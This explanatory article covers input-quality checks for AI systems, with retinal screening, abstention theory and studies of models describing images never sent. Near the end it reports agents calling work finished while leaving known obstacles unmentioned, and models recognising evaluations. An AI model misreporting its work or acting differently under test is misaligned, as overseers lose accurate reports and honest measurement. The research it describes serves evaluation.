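# Training AI systems to check whether their inputs are fit for the task before acting

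## What an input check does and the two errors it can make

In an input check, an AI system decides whether its input is good enough for the task before it answers or acts. Engineers also call this check a gate. The input may be a medical scan, or a question with some text attached. For an agent, an AI system that works by operating software, the input includes the state of the files and accounts it is about to change.

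Diabetes can damage the retina, and this damage (diabetic retinopathy) can lead to blindness if nobody catches it early. Google deployed a model in 11 Thai clinics to detect the damage in photographs that nurses took of patients' eyes. Some photographs were blurred or partly dark. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the system might call such an image "ungradable" because the defect could hide anatomy needed for a definite result. This label is the output of an input check. It describes the photograph and doesn't indicate whether the eye is diseased.

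MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, and that those patients then had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses sometimes believed that the rejected scan showed a healthy eye. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a tension between the model's quality threshold and the images that clinics with few resources can produce.

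### Fit for which task?

An input is fit if it contains what the task needs. How good it looks is a poor guide to whether it does. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration added an artificial lesion to a brain scan and then reconstructed the image from less and less data. The lesion vanished at eight-fold acceleration with both a conventional method and an AI one. The conventional image was visibly bad, but the AI image looked good enough for diagnosis. They also cite a study of liver scans in which readers rated the quality of low-dose, AI-reconstructed images slightly higher than that of standard ones (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5) but found only 84.5% of the tumours in them, against 98.8% in the standard images. The lower dose may account for some of that loss, since the study changed the dose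 and the reconstruction method together.

The same photograph can also be fit for answering one question but not another. Muddamsetty and Moeslund (2021), in *Multi-level Quality Assessment of Retinal Fundus Images using Deep Convolution Neural Networks*, note that a reader can still assess an eye for glaucoma if the optic nerve head is clear, even when a shadow covers the macula, the centre of the retina. A photograph can also be good enough to justify sending a patient to a specialist but not good enough to justify sending them home. In *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam*, graders who judged a photograph inadequate but could see serious disease in it recorded the disease and referred the patient.

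Inputs fall short in several ways, and the same kinds turn up in very different systems.

| Kind of unfitness | Imaging | Text | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The camera produced no image | "Summarise the attached report", with no attachment | The file to edit does not exist |
| Degraded | Blur hides the small vessels | Half the lines of a scanned contract are illegible | A log breaks off midway |
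| Wrong kind of thing | A cross-sectional eye scan goes to a model for retinal photographs | A lease goes to a tool for summarising medical letters | The login opens the test database, and the task concerns the live one |
| Insufficient or contradictory | The label says left eye and the anatomy says right | A dosage question omits the patient's weight | Two orders match "refund the last order" |
| Out of date | Last year's photograph stands in for today's eye | A price list has since changed | Another program renamed the files after the agent listed them |

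*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version for questions, in which F(c, q) is the set of answers that a context c supports for a question q. The question is answerable if that set has exactly one member, and under-specified otherwise. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether language models withhold answers when they should, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give. Without the dog's weight, the set contains a different dose for every possible weight. Adding "she weighs 12 kg" leaves only one answer, 60 mg. If the context says both that she weighs 12 kg and that she weighs 20 kg, no dose agrees with all of it and the set is empty.

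The definition works best when a task has one right answer and a list of facts that the answer depends on. Most real cases are less clear. Someone has to decide how much general knowledge counts as context, and a request for a poem can be fit even though it has many good answers.

An input check also requires the model to withhold an answer when it detects a gap. After Gu and colleagues trained one reasoning model with plain reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises, it detected the gap in 77.8% of under-specified questions but withheld an answer in only 63.6%.

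### What an input check is not

To abstain is to withhold an answer or action, and an unfit input is only one reason to do so. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, separates three grounds: the query is unanswerable, the model lacks confidence in its response, or the query or response conflicts with human values. Distinguishing these grounds is useful because their remedies differ.

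A sharp photograph of an eye on the border between mild and moderate disease is a fit input, but a hard one. Retaking it would not help, though a second reader might. A question about the mayor of a small town in 1950 may be well posed even if the model never learned the answer, and the remedy is to look it up. A request for help with a crime can be complete, and better information would not make it acceptable. For this reason, Kirichenko and colleagues leave refusals on grounds of safety, policy or copyright out of their main concern. They do count questions as "stale" if the answers changed after the model's training, although in that case the model is out of date and the input may be fine.

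Machine learning has an older distinction that does not match this one exactly. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot recover the right answer for inputs of that kind, from novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike the training data. Ambiguity can arise because the input lacks a needed feature, which makes it unfit, or because the model is too simple for the pattern, which is not a fault in the input. Novel inputs can also be unfit, like readings from a broken sensor, or fit, like a flawless photograph of a rare disease that a specialist might read easily.

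### A likely answer from a useless input

The probability that a model's answer will be right is an unreliable measure of whether its input is fit for the task. Bad input often lowers that probability, but a model can still be right for reasons that have nothing to do with the input.

*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared two screening systems on 1,716 diabetes patients in Germany, all of whom an ophthalmologist also examined. One of the systems, IDx-DR, gave no result for 571 patients because their images were missing, incomplete or unreadable. The published rates imply that about 441 of those patients had no disease serious enough to refer. A program that ignored the images and always reported "no referral needed" would have been right for 77% of the 571, but it would have missed disease that needed attention in about 130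 people.

Language models show a similar split. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, and used AUROC to measure how well different signals separated the two groups. For an input check, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfit input gets a worse score than a randomly chosen fit one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Classifiers built on the models' confidence in their own answers scored 0.64 to 0.84 at separating right answers from wrong ones, but only 0.54 to 0.67 at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Classifiers that read the models' internal activations scored 0.97 to 0.99 on answerability.

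That last figure overstates how well the method works, as Wagner points out, since a classifier that saw only the words of the questions reached 0.87. On real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false assumption, the wording is a much weaker clue. The internal classifiers fell to between 0.69 and 0.73 on these questions, while answer confidence scored between 0.50 and 0.58. The internal signal is therefore moderate at best on natural questions, but answer confidence is weak on both sets. The models answered questions with false premises about as fluently as sound ones.

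### False acceptance and false rejection

A check can wrongly accept an unfit input (a false acceptance) or wrongly reject a fit one (a false rejection). The false acceptance rate is the share of unfit inputs that the check accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of fit inputs that it rejects. Coverage is the share of all inputs on which the system goes ahead.

*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) reports an almost pure case of false acceptance. At a health centre in Punjab, human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable. The AI system flagged four of these and accepted the other 46, a false acceptance rate of 92%. The 46 included all 21 ungradable eyes that had cataracts. The system rejected no fit images, and its coverage was above 99%.

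False rejection is the opposite error. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of retinal screening in practice, cites a deployment in which the AI classified 36% of images as ungradable and the ophthalmologist 16%. Even if the AI caught every image the ophthalmologist would have rejected, it also rejected a further 20% of all images, or nearly a quarter of the readable ones. Clinicians differ on which images are readable, so both error rates depend on whose judgement is used as the standard.

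Neither coverage nor the error among accepted inputs means much alone. In the German study, IDx-DR detected 165 of the 313 patients with referable disease, missed 18 and returned no result for 130. It therefore found 90% of those it accepted but 53% of all 313. The rival system, RetCAD, scored every available image, including those it marked as poor. It found 70% of the cases among patients with images and 60% among all patients, so which system ranks higher depends on whether patients without a result are counted. The outcome also depends on what happens after a rejection. If everyone without a usable result sees an ophthalmologist, IDx-DR misses 2 severe cases and RetCAD misses 13, but IDx-DR sends 900 patients for examination and RetCAD sends 369.

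A check that declares every input inadequate makes no false acceptances and no errors on accepted inputs, since it accepts none, but it is useless. In Punjab, this always-reject policy would have caught all 50 ungradable eyes and turned away the other 636. It would get a perfect score on a test made up only of unfit inputs, so any fair test has to include fit ones.

Adding the two error rates together shows whether a check can tell fit inputs from unfit ones. A check that rejects 30% of inputs at random will wrongly reject 30% of the fit ones and wrongly accept 70% of the unfit ones. Whatever share it rejects, the two rates add up to 100%. They also add up to 100% for a check that rejects everything, which has an AUROC of 0.5 because it gives every input the same score. A check that can tell fit from unfit brings the sum well below 100%. The Punjab system's sum was 92%, only slightly better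 than chance, and its fault was accepting unfit inputs too readily.

### When is an answer worth the risk?

Some rule has to say how sure is sure enough. The classic one comes from C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), and it follows from a short calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining earns 0. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected score for answering is

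q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−L) = (1 + L)q − L.

Abstaining earns nothing, so answering pays only when (1 + L)q is greater than L, that is, when

q > L / (1 + L).

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns (L = 1), the threshold for answering is a 50% chance of being right. If it loses four times as many (L = 4), the threshold is 80%. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.4 when L = 1 and −0.5 when L = 4.

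*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule in terms of a cost c for rejecting, where an error costs 1. The system predicts only when the probability of the predicted class exceeds 1 − c. A rejection cost of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.8, the same as L = 4. The rule does not require an exact probability, because every q above 0.8 leads to the same decision.

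Under this scoring, a policy of always rejecting earns 0. This is worse than Chow's rule whenever some inputs exceed the rule's threshold for answering, but with L = 4 it is better than answering everything and being right 70% of the time. An ideal decision-maker would still pick out the inputs worth answering, but Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model trained on such a score can drift towards refusing everything.

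Chow's rule also considers only how likely an answer is to be right, so it can accept a guess that ignores the input. The program that ignores the photographs is right 77% of the time on the German patients without a result, so it passes the threshold at L = 1 and even at L = 3, where the threshold is 0.75. It would fail at L = 4. In a population where 95% of people need no referral, the same blind guess would pass at any L below 19. Penalizing missed disease more heavily than needless referrals would help, but it would still not show whether the answer came from the image.

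Wagner's remedy uses two thresholds, one for whether the question is answerable and one for whether the answer is likely to be right. The model answers only when it clears both. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter model, with the same limits on both kinds of error, this policy kept 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single threshold on answer confidence.

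## What current models do when the input is missing or unfit

Developers should measure how a model handles missing or unfit inputs before training it to check for them. When asked about a scan that was never attached, some models already decline to read it, while others describe it in detail. Without this baseline, developers can't easily tell whether training taught the model to recognise bad inputs or only made it more hesitant.

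The tester starts with a fit input and damages it in one known way. They might remove the image but keep the question, delete a number from a word problem, replace a chest X-ray with a brain scan, or pair one patient's X-ray with another patient's notes. The model gets the damaged version and, as a control, the intact one. Several of the best-known tests leave out the control, so they measure only false acceptance (how often the model accepts an unfit input).

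To test whether a model notices that an image is missing, the tester must not say so in the prompt. Otherwise, the test shows only what the model does after being told.

### Images that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 questions about images, spread evenly across 20 categories, with no image attached. One question asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". A response counted as a "mirage" if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

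The models invented specific findings. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported small haemorrhages and clusters of yellowish deposits near the centre when asked to check a non-existent photograph of a retina for diabetic retinopathy. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. GPT-5 also wrote a normal report for a chest X-ray that did not exist. A false all-clear may be the most dangerous kind of mirage, because it will not prompt anyone to look at the image again, as an invented disease usually will.

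When Asadi and colleagues then added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence in the data, most models' mirage rates rose to between 90 and 100%. Responses acknowledged the missing input more often in the models' consumer apps than when software called the models directly, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed that difference. The same mismatch can occur in real systems when a program lists an attachment whose upload then fails.

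### Good scores without the image

Models can answer many questions about images from the wording alone. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six standard benchmarks and found that, without the images, they kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Guessing accounts for some of this, since one of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, half of which a model could get right by chance. Guessing explains less on MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images with up to five options each. Random guessing would get about 20% of these right, but GPT-5.1 got 44% without the images and 61.5% with them.

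The most striking case was a small language model that could not process images. Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On test questions held back from training, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The trained model had learned patterns in how the questions and answer options were written.

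In a comparison relevant to testing whether models notice missing inputs, Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images, but this time told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On one of them, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model scored higher in 23 subjects when it wasn't told about the missing image and in five when it was. The researchers suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question, while a model that proceeds as if it had an image also draws on subtler cues, but they did not look inside the model to confirm this.

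Text still influences models' answers when an image is present. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave models a chest X-ray with accompanying clinical text and asked whether the X-ray was normal or abnormal. GPT-5 was right in 83% of cases. When the researchers swapped in an X-ray from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5 still gave the answer that matched the text 82% of the time. When they swapped the text instead, its accuracy dropped to 18%.

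Following the text was reasonable, since GPT-5 scored 83% from the text alone and 67% from the image alone. But a conflict between the two can mean that one of them belongs to someone else, which an input check should catch. The task allowed only "normal" or "abnormal" as answers, so it can't show whether any model detected the conflict.

If training gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, GPT-5.1 would earn about 0.44 points per question on MicroVQA without images by answering, and nothing by reporting that the image is missing. By Chow's rule, answering would still earn more on average if wrong answers were penalized by less than about 0.8 points. Rewarding correct answers on questions like these therefore teaches a model to ignore a missing image. To learn to look at the image, a model needs questions whose answers change when the image changes.

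To find such questions, Asadi and colleagues propose running every candidate model without images and discarding each question that any model answers correctly. With three models, this filter left 240 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on those 240 with the images restored, which is worse than guessing. The filter partly explains the low score, because it keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. But a model that relied on the images should not score below chance, so GPT-5.1 was probably still following the wording.

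### Why the rates differ

A second missing-image study found that models invented answers far less often overall. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked three newer models to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a skin mole, again with no image. Some prompts opened with the patient's age, sex and race, such as "I am a 65-year-old white man", and others gave no patient details. Across about 11,700 responses, the models declined 82% of the time because there was no image and invented a diagnosis the other 18% (Sapio, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, 2026).

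The 18% is an average over three models that behaved very differently. The rates that Vohra published for each condition imply roughly these shares of invented diagnoses:

| Model | No patient description | With a description | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 51% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | under 1% | under 1% |

GPT-5.4 produced about 90% of the fabrications. A tester who left it out would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

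The prompt doesn't explain why these rates are lower than those in *Mirage*, because Vohra's prompts all included the false line about one attachment, which should have raised the rates. Asadi and colleagues had used almost the same prompt on Gemini 3 Pro, and the diseases it invented together outnumbered its "normal" results and its refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked without a patient description, invented a diagnosis in about 6% of chest X-ray requests and even fewer of the others. Vohra's test differed in using a newer model and in requiring it to fill in a form that asked whether an image was present and let it leave the diagnosis blank. Giving the model a place to record "no diagnosis" may have helped, and it takes almost no effort. It is not enough by itself, because GPT-5.4 had the same form and filled in a diagnosis about half the time.

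Small changes in wording also changed the rates a lot. Claude never diagnosed the missing mole when the prompt gave no patient description. When the speaker was a 65-year-old white man, it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses. Changing "skin mole" to "skin lesion" in that same prompt reduced this to zero. The same change had little effect on GPT-5.4 in its own most affected skin prompt, where it named the same condition in 62% of responses with one word and 65% with the other. A test that used only one phrasing could have rated Claude as perfectly safe or almost completely unsafe.

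Melanoma is more common in older white men, so the choice of disease may reflect real statistics as well as bias in the training data. Vohra's experiment cannot separate the two, but in either case group statistics are not a substitute for examining the mole.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and counted deceptive responses. The rate was 9% for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, and 87% for its predecessor, o3. OpenAI had trained the newer model for this kind of case by removing important content from users' requests, disabling tools or making them return errors, and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task.

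The 9% is hard to compare with the *Mirage* average of over 60%, which included GPT-5, because the two tests used different questions and some of the *Mirage* runs had reasoning switched off. The measures also differ. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, while Asadi and colleagues counted any confident description of an absent image, whether or not the model had detected that it was missing. The drop from 87% to 9% on a single test is better evidence than any comparison across the studies, and it suggests that training can remove most of this failure, at least on inputs like those in the training set. OpenAI did not report alongside this result how often the model claimed that an image was missing when it was there.

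### False alarms on sound images

*MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) showed models a grid of four or nine medical images and asked whether one of them did not belong. The odd one out might be upside down, come from a different kind of scanner or show the wrong part of the body. As a control, which the missing-image tests lack, 705 of the 1,880 tasks had no outlier, and the right answer was to say so.

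The tasks fall into five tiers:

- basic mismatches of orientation or scan type
- finer differences between images from varied sources
- larger grids of nine images
- wrong anatomy or viewpoint
- glaring problems that should make a clinician stop, such as a gross abnormality

Most of the 17 models did badly on the fault-free grids, where accuracy ranged from 2.9% to 64.1%, compared with 95.7% for a human expert. Qwen3-VL-8B scored lowest on these grids, although it was right on 68.9% of the faulty ones. If used to screen inputs, it would have caught many bad ones but rejected nearly all the good ones. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google, scored highest on the fault-free grids but was right on only 44.6% of the faulty ones. The best overall score among the models was 63.2%, compared with 88.4% for the human expert.

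All 17 models did worse on the nine-image grids than on the four-image grids of the first two tiers. Some of that drop isn't evidence of weaker perception, because random guessing also succeeds less often when there are more images. Question format also made a large difference. MedGemma located the odd image in 86.1% of cases when it could answer in its own words, but in only 23.6% when it had to pick from a list.

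Khan and colleagues tested small or older models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano and several open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 may do much better. Checking a grid for a possible intruder is also an artificial task, and asking about an outlier may encourage a model to find one. In the *Mirage* test, nobody asked the models to check the input, and they mostly went ahead. Khan and colleagues asked about a fault, and many models reported one that did not exist. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is loose, but a developer who tests only one kind of prompt could easily mistake a model's habit of agreeing with the question for a working input check.

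### Missing facts in text

A missing fact can be harder to notice than a missing image because the question may still read well without it. In *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan and colleagues (2025) deleted a necessary number from mathematical word problems. Models trained to reason step by step produced much longer answers to these problems than to the intact ones. They often identified early on that the problem might be unsolvable but kept working on it. Models without that training gave shorter answers and pointed out the missing information sooner.

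Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar on a wider range of questions. They tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, which draws on 20 datasets, and reported that reasoning training made models 24% worse on average at withholding answers. Larger models were not much better than smaller ones.

Both results are from early to mid-2025, and reasoning models have since improved on AbstentionBench. OpenAI reported that o3 had a recall of 0.44 and gpt-5-thinking 0.53, where recall is the share of questions a model should decline that it actually declines. The newer model therefore still answered nearly half of them. This gain is small compared with the fall from 87% to 9% on missing images, possibly because OpenAI's training included requests with important content removed, while AbstentionBench also covers false assumptions, questions with no known answer and other problems where nothing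 is visibly missing. Recall also doesn't measure how often a model declines questions it should answer.

### Not noticing, going on regardless, and not telling the user

A model that gives a diagnosis without an image may not have detected that the image was missing, or it may have detected this and answered anyway, perhaps without telling the user. These failures need different remedies. Better detection does little to help a model that already detects the gap and still answers, which happened in a sizeable share of cases in the experiment by Gu and colleagues.

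Vohra's form separated some of these cases because it had one field for the diagnosis and another for the reasoning. In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in the reasoning that there was no image but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. Some of these diagnoses had a qualifier such as "pending dermoscopy" (an examination of the skin under magnification). A program that read only the diagnosis field would have passed a suspected cancer to the next step, even though a person who read only the reasoning would have counted the response as a refusal.

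The field for recording whether an image was present did not help. Claude marked it "true" in all 100 responses to that prompt, including the six in which it left the diagnosis blank. Across the whole experiment, no response combined "false" in that field with a diagnosis, so a rule blocking such responses would have blocked nothing. The surrounding software can more reliably confirm that the image file arrived, which requires no judgement from the model. That check doesn't establish whether the file shows the right organ, so the model still has to check the content.

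GPT-5.4's made-up answers were harder to interpret. In its most affected chest X-ray condition, it gave 77 diagnoses, and none of the explanations mentioned the missing image. The model may not have noticed, or it may have noticed and not said so. Its written answers look the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as the model's hidden reasoning or classifiers that read its internal activations, like those Wagner used on unanswerable questions.

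An agent's final report to the user should be tested separately. An agent that cannot find a file it needs may do the rest of the job correctly and then describe the whole job as finished. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The system card's overview, discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), refers to "known obstacles", which suggests that the models had detected the obstacles but didn't report them, in which case better detection would not have fixed the problem.

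The same overview notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. This could affect any test that uses deliberately broken inputs. A question about a chart with no chart attached is easy to recognise as a test, and a model may be more careful with it than with a failed upload in the middle of a long job. Developers can reduce that risk by taking some test cases from real failures in their logs.

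## Defining and labelling adequate images in medicine

Most images unfit for diagnosis are harder to recognize than a missing scan. Before a developer can train a model to reject them, someone has to decide how poor an image must be to count as unfit and label thousands of examples. Much of the experience with this comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, which begins with tiny bulges and bleeds in the blood vessels of the retina, often before the patient notices any change in sight. A camera photographs the retina through the pupil, and a trained grader or a program checks the photograph for these signs to determine who needs a specialist.

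Graders call a photograph gradable if it is good enough to give the diagnosis asked for. The quality needed depends on the sign they are looking for. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (Looker, Nyangoma and colleagues, 2012) sets out the Scottish national programme's grading scale. A single dot-sized bleed or bulge is enough for a grade of mild disease, while four or more larger bleeds in both the upper and the lower half of the retina are one sign of severe disease. A slight blur can hide the single dot but leave the larger bleeds visible.

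### Three ways to judge quality

Delfino and colleagues describe three ways to measure the quality of a medical image. The simplest is to have several radiologists rate their impression of each image from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), then average the scores. This is fairly cheap, but one radiologist's 3 may be another's 4, and the score isn't tied to any particular diagnosis.

A program can compute physical measures of image quality without human readers. One is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is roughly how strongly a structure stands out from random speckle. Another, the root mean squared error (RMSE), requires a reference image and measures how much pixel brightness differs from it.

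A task-based assessment measures image quality by how often readers answer a clinical question correctly from the images. The correct answers are known in advance and may come from another kind of scan, a panel of experts, or a test object containing a known number of artificial lesions.

The three can conflict sharply. In the brain-scan experiment described earlier, the AI image that had lost its lesion had a lower RMSE than a conventional image that still showed it. This can happen because RMSE averages over every pixel, and the lesion the doctor wants to see may cover very few of them. Suppose an image has 256 by 256 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255. Speckle that shifts every pixel by 2 levels gives an RMSE of 2. Erasing a 50-pixel lesion that stood out by 40 levels, and leaving everything else perfect, gives an RMSE of only about 1.1, because the lesion covers less than a thousandth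 of the image.

Readers' impressions don't protect against this, because they can be wrong in the same direction as the physical measures. In the study of liver scans mentioned earlier, readers preferred the AI images, which also had the better signal-to-noise ratio for tumours (4.2 against 3.5), but they found fewer tumours in them. AI processing can also add false details. Delfino and colleagues mention a 30-year-old man whose hip scan falsely showed damaged cartilage after a neural network had reconstructed it.

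### Why the task-based measure is right, and why few people use it

Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, give the task-based idea a mathematical form. Let Y be the answer to the clinical question, such as whether there is a lesion, and let X be the image. V is a family of possible readers, for example all the classifiers that a certain neural network could become through training. The usable information in the images is

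I_V(X → Y) = H(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the images, and H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after the best reader in the family has looked. If half the patients have a lesion, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If the best reader is 90% sure each time and right 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the images hold about 0.53 usable bits. If blur leaves even the best reader at 50% for every patient, the usable information is zero, even if the images look good.

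The measure depends on the reader as well as the image. Image processing can therefore increase the usable information, for example by making a faint lesion easier for a limited reader to see, but not the total information, which is what an ideal reader could extract. Delfino and colleagues likewise warn that AI enhancement cannot by itself add any fact about the patient that the scanner didn't record.

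Lu and colleagues tested the measure on a simplified problem of restoring MRI images. Its values rose and fell with the standard measure of how well a reader separates images with and without a lesion, and it still registered differences when the standard measure was near its maximum. The test was a simulation, so it is limited evidence of how the measure would perform in a clinic.

The main obstacle to task-based assessment is the labour of establishing the truth for every image, recruiting several readers and organising the sessions. The result may hold only for the scanner settings, software, staff and diagnosis tested. A general-purpose scanner has so many uses that testing each one isn't feasible. Delfino and colleagues explain that many imaging devices therefore enter the US market with very general approved uses, based on laboratory tests and overall image quality. A manufacturer can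 supply evidence for a specific task, but a hospital can't assume that anyone has tested the device for the task it has in mind.

Task-based scores are also hard to use for building an input check, because they describe a set of images and the check has to judge each image individually. A single correct reading doesn't show that a photograph is fit for the task, since the reader may have been right by luck.

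Most developers compromise by asking an expert to judge whether each photograph would show signs of disease if there were any. This judgement is still subjective, but it is much more useful than a general score out of five because it concerns a particular task.

### Good, usable and reject

One common scheme for retinal photographs has three labels. "Good" means the photograph has no real defects and all signs of disease would be clear. "Usable" means it has some defects, but an eye doctor could still make out the main structures and any lesions. "Reject" means even a specialist couldn't give a reliable diagnosis from it.

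The middle label, "usable", matters most for an input check. Photographs taken in ordinary clinics often have a blurred edge or uneven lighting, and a scheme with only "good" and "bad" encourages graders to label such photographs "bad". Adding a "usable" label gives the training data many images that look imperfect but are still fit for diagnosis. A model trained on them may learn what matters for the diagnosis rather than only how to recognise flaws.

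The labels are only as reliable as the agreement between the people who assign them. *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers* (Ong’ang’o, Mashedi and colleagues, 2023) compared graders at two county hospitals in Kenya. Nurses or clinical officers with training in eye care photographed 308 diabetes patients and graded the images. A county ophthalmologist and then a retina specialist graded the same images, each without seeing the earlier grades.

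The initial graders found 89.4% of the images gradable, the county ophthalmologists 80.5% and the specialist 82.8%. The county ophthalmologists and the specialist accepted similar shares but often disagreed about which images were gradable. Of the 105 images the specialist rejected, the initial graders accepted 46 and the county ophthalmologists accepted 34. Both groups accepted 30 of the 105 (29%).

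The published totals also imply that the county ophthalmologists rejected about 50 images that the specialist could read, whereas the first graders rejected fewer than ten such images. If the specialist's judgement is the standard, the first graders were lenient, with a false acceptance rate of nearly half and hardly any false rejections. The county ophthalmologists were about as strict as the specialist overall but rejected a partly different set of images.

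Raw agreement makes this look better than it is. The county ophthalmologists and the specialist agreed on roughly 86% of images. But since each accepted more than 80%, two people accepting images at random at those rates would agree about 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by taking the agreement above chance and dividing it by the most that was possible:

(0.86 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.53.

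A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no more than chance, so the doctors were about halfway.

*Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* offers similar evidence. In its 100 cases from a remote screening programme in a city, readers agreed 87% of the time on whether an eye had at least moderate disease, but only 77% on whether the images were gradable. Readers seem to find it harder to agree on whether a photograph can be read than on what it shows.

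These disagreements can affect patients. The Kenyan first graders accepted 46 images that the specialist considered unreadable, and recorded 34 of them as showing no disease. Ong’ang’o and colleagues do not report how many of those eyes were healthy, so those results may have been correct.

Some of the variation arises because one label is used for several tasks. The Kenyan graders looked for both retinopathy in general and swelling at the macula. The specialist gave a retinopathy grade to 12 images in which the macula was ungradable, and four of them showed severe or more advanced disease. With a single label for each image, the specialist would have had to either reject these images, losing four urgent findings, or call them gradable, implying that the macula was fine.

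A developer can address this by collecting a separate label for each task. Graders will still disagree on some images, so it helps to keep every grader's verdict. If two out of three graders accept a photograph, the developer can train the model towards a score of 0.67 instead of taking the majority vote, which would teach the model that the photograph is certainly fit. Dropping disputed images makes the classifier's test results look better, but it removes the images on which a clinic most needs help.

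### From labels to a working check

The classifier itself is fairly ordinary. A neural network takes in the photograph and estimates the probabilities of the labels "good", "usable" and "reject", which add up to 1. During training, the developer adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the label the graders chose. The system then adds the probabilities of "good" and "usable" to get an adequacy score, and goes ahead if that score is above a threshold.

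Suppose the network returns 0.15 for good, 0.45 for usable and 0.40 for reject. "Usable" is the most likely label, so a check that takes the top label will accept the photograph. But the adequacy score is 0.60, so a check with a threshold of 0.75 will reject it.

AutoMorph, a program by Zhou and colleagues (2022) that measures the blood vessels in retinal photographs, applies this kind of extra strictness. It combines the estimates of several networks and rejects photographs that would otherwise be accepted if the combined confidence is too low. With this step, the program wrongly accepted 76% fewer unfit images.

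A rule like this can only move photographs from accepted to rejected, so every fit photograph it moves becomes a false rejection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic has 900 fit photographs and 100 unfit ones, and that the basic check wrongly accepts 25 of the unfit ones. A 76% reduction leaves 6. If the stricter rule also rejects another 5% of the fit photographs, the clinic avoids 19 false acceptances but adds 45 false rejections. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what happens to the 45 patients. The rule changes the balance between the two kinds of error without making the network better at telling fit photographs from unfit ones.

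AutoMorph also shows that quality labels made for one task may not suit another. Graders devised the three labels for diagnosing eye disease, but AutoMorph measures features such as vessel width. A photograph may be clear enough for diagnosis but too blurry to measure the thinnest vessels accurately. Anyone who borrows quality labels from another project should check a sample of them against the new task.

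### The Thai clinics

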